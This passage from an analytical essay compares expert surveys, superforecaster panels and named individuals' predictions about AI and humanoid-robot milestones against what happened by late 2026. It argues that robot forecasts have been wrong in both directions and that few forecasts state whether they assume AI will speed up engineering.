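| Install the electrical wiring in a new house | 2040 | Not met |
| Routinely prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 2045 | Met in substance |
| Solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2050 | Met, with some human guidance |

The mathematics came about two decades earlier than the survey forecast. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge guided the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end. The survey's wording allowed no further human input, so a strict judge might not count this proof. The theorems might not count either,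 because AI agents may still explain their results too poorly to write the paper alone, as Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) notes.

Robots have achieved only one of the four physical tasks, the race. The humanoid that beat the human half-marathon record averaged a pace that would cover 5 km in just under 12 minutes, faster than any person has run that distance. Towels are easier to fold than other laundry, and robots already fold them reliably, but at about two-thirds of a person's speed.

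The researchers expected a robot to wire a house five years before AI could prove publishable theorems and ten years before it could solve a famous open problem, which was the wrong order. Just over a year later, Erdil used Moravec's paradox to predict the correct one.

Some respondents also named an occupation they thought would be among the last to become fully automatable. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77 and healthcare with 56. Construction and repair did not make the top five. Perhaps people see the difficulties of their own work more easily than those of an electrician's.

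In the 2025 journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compare the answers with those from 2016. Researchers now expected the jobs of surgeons, shop assistants and truck drivers to become automatable later than they had thought in 2016, and the job of AI researcher earlier. That fits what has happened since. But forecasts for 15 of the 18 tasks from 2016 also moved later, including tasks done on a computer, so the change was partly a general loss of optimism. Expectations about manual tasks changed little in ChatGPT's first year. Between 2022 and 2023 there was no clear change in the expected wait for laundry or LEGO, while the wait for the running race fell by about three and a half years.

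### Asking about AGI without asking about robots

In the 2023 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation, the date was 2116. The 69-year difference is puzzling because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues can't explain it, but one of their suggestions is that people think of physical handling when they picture a job but not when they picture a task.

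That may be part of the explanation, but wording alone can change these numbers a lot. Some respondents named the year when they thought the chance would reach 50%, while others gave the chance for fixed years. On the question about tasks, the first group's answers implied a wait of 17 years and the second group's implied 34.

Newer surveys often leave robots out on purpose. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May 2026 about artificial general intelligence. Its definition requires an AI to outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every "primarily non-physical occupation", on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks they do, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Assuming that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such an AI exists, the median expert expected it in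 2050 and the median superforecaster (a forecaster with an unusually accurate record) expected it in 2047.

An AI could meet this definition while no robot could fit a pipe, stock a shelf or help a patient out of bed. The definition also leaves out the physical parts of office jobs, such as an engineer's visit to a building site. Epoch AI classifies about two-thirds of the tasks in its US database as not remote work, so AI could reach the milestone without automating most kinds of task.

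Yet the dates hardly differ from those in the 2023 survey. AI researchers in that survey gave 2047 for a milestone that included all physical work, and the panel gave 2050 for one that included almost none. If physical work is the harder part, the broader milestone should have the later date. The people, the years and the exact questions all differ, but there is little sign in these numbers that respondents considered robots separately.

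The institute's panel has also made narrower forecasts. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Wladawsky-Berger reports that the panel gave only a 20% chance that AI would substantially help with a highly complex mathematical problem by 2030. The Riemann proof came about a year later. In a forecast about physical work, the panel expected driverless cars to have 20% of the US ride-hailing market by the end of 2030. That forecast is unresolved, and nothing suggests that driverless cars will reach that share decades early. Waymo served five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, according to Brooks's *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026).

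### Predictions with names and dates

Individuals have been more willing to make firm predictions about robots. *MetaTrend Robotics* (2024) collects some of the boldest, including one from the investor Vinod Khosla and a predicted price of $20,000 from Elon Musk, who runs Tesla. Musk told investors in January 2025 that Tesla planned to build about 10,000 Optimus humanoids that year, but that he expected it to build several thousand. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips used to train robot models, made his prediction to reporters in March 2025, and Sergey Levine of Physical Intelligence made his in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

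| Date | Forecaster | Prediction | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | Brooks | No robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks before 2028 | Very likely right |
| January 2018 | Brooks | Dexterous robot hands generally available between 2030 and 2040 | Open |
| December 2024 | Khosla | Possibly a billion two-legged robots by 2040 | Open |
| January 2025 | Musk | Several thousand Optimus robots built in 2025 | Missed |
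| March 2025 | Huang | Humanoids in wide use in factories in under five years | Open |
| March 2025 | Brooks | Robots' practical dexterity still "pathetic" beside human hands beyond 2036 | Open |
| September 2025 | Levine | Median of 2030 for a robot that can run a household by itself | Open |

Tesla missed its target by a wide margin. Omdia counted at most a few hundred Tesla humanoids shipped in 2025. That count may exclude robots Tesla kept for its own use, but probably not thousands of them.

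Brooks has the longest public forecasting record. In 2018 he made dated predictions about robots, self-driving cars and spaceflight, and promised to score them every January until 2050. He concludes that he was, if anything, a little too optimistic. In mid-2026 he closed two robot predictions 18 months early. One was about care for the elderly, where he had seen no reliable demonstration of any task, such as getting someone out of bed. The other was that no robot would carry parcels from the van to inside the front door before 2028.

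Brooks's format makes it easier to be right, though. Most of his predictions are that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year, so they fail only if it happens early and count as correct even if it never happens. They are a useful warning against hype but give little indication of when the robot will come. Brooks also grades his own predictions. He counts himself right when a product seems to do what he ruled out but relies on human help behind the scenes, as he thinks Waymo's taxis do.

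His prediction about homes will probably be the most disputed. He predicted that before 2026 no laboratory would demonstrate a robot that could get around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter, and in mid-2026 he wrote that none had yet done so. Physical Intelligence's robots have tidied bedrooms in unfamiliar homes, but they didn't have to climb stairs. A less sceptical judge could accept a lower standard and score the prediction differently.

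Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, cites a humanoid company's chief executive who expects humanoids to be in 10% of US households by 2030. That would take about 13 million robots, but IDC forecasts about half a million shipments worldwide in 2030. Buntz (2025), in *The $15 billion bet*, quotes a vaguer industry forecast that "many homes" will have one, though probably not until 2030. That forecast can't be scored without an agreed definition of "many".

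Nearly all of these forecasters have a financial stake in robotics. Musk's, Levine's and Brooks's companies make robots or robot models, and Huang's company sells them computing power. Their forecasts may still be right, but people without such a stake rarely publish forecasts with dates.

### Have forecasters underestimated robots too?

Most forecasts of what AI could do on computers were too cautious. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the public greatly underestimated progress, AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd himself had predicted that AI would score 32% on a hard mathematics benchmark by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.

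Other scorecards show smaller errors. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts were mostly close, though one was 20 percentage points too low. Planned Obsolescence scored ten predictions for 2026, none of them about robots, and judged that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than expected. Mathematics was furthest ahead of schedule, while logistics, such as planning a wedding, was only on schedule.

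The few robot forecasts that can be checked were wrong in both directions. Robots first did most of Holson's household tasks sooner than he expected, and the AI researchers gave robots up to ten years to achieve a race result that took them less than three. But Tesla built fewer humanoids than Musk predicted, and Moravec expected a robot to clean the bathroom too early. So Todd's finding may hold for a robot's first success at a task, but it doesn't seem to hold for products. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic about software, while Musk was far too optimistic about Tesla's humanoids.

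State of AI's *Why we were wrong about humanoids* revisits its prediction that investment in humanoids would trail off because companies would struggle to find buyers. Investment instead rose from $1.4 billion in 2024 to about $3 billion in 2025. The rise in funding doesn't rule out State of AI's view that its doubts about deployment may still prove right.

This is a very short record. A forecaster who correctly gives five independent milestones an 80% chance each will still see three or fewer happen about a quarter of the time. Distinguishing a good forecaster from a lucky one would take dozens of resolved questions about robots.

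Forecasting sites are adding questions about robots, but many have loose terms. In July 2026, 112 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 74% chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn new tasks from video would sell for under $20,000 before 2030, up from 45% in October 2025. One reason forecasters listed was that many robots, including humanoids, already cost less than that. The remaining doubt is therefore about learning from video, and the headline question doesn't specify how hard the tasks must be or how often the robot must succeed.

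Small groups of forecasters can also produce odd estimates. In Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024), 23 forecasters estimated that people would buy 3.47 million humanoids for domestic tasks before 2031. If shipments grew steadily to IDC's forecast for 2030, only about a million humanoids would ship for all purposes from 2025 through 2030.

### Is faster engineering already in the forecast?

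Two forecasters can agree about robots and still give very different dates, if only one of them expects AI to speed up the engineering. Suppose a robot needs N more years of work at today's pace, and AI makes the work S times faster from year a onwards. The robot then arrives after

T = a + (N − a)/S

years. If N is 15, a is 3 and S is 3 (all invented values), the wait is 7 years instead of 15. A published date of 2041 could therefore mean that the forecaster expects no help from AI, or that the forecaster expects a great deal of help with a much harder problem.

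Few forecasters state whether they assume AI will speed up technological progress. AI Impacts told respondents to assume only that human science would continue without major disruption. In answer to a separate question, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, within two years of machines being able to do every task better than people, and an 80% chance that it would within thirty years. So most respondents probably weren't counting on a sudden acceleration when they gave dates for laundry and wiring.

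Brooks expects slow change even after a technology works, arguing that the inventions that reshaped the economy, such as electric light and container shipping, each took more than 50 years of large-scale use to do so. Binder would reply, as would Davidson and Hadshar, that none of those inventions could design or build more of themselves. In the reasons quoted in Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*, professional forecasters mention energy use, speed, cost and the large number of robots needed to replace seven million jobs, but not AI doing the engineering.

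Newman wrote in September 2026 that many people in San Francisco's AI scene expect capable robots to follow capable AI soon, although the public has no robot to try as it had ChatGPT. His newsletter's guess is that they will arrive a few years after AI can handle most knowledge work, which at least makes clear what the timing depends on. Surveys could use the same form by asking researchers how long after AI can do nearly all remote work a robot will be able to wire a house, then asking again on the assumption that AI does none of the engineering. The difference between the two answers would show how much help they expect from AI.
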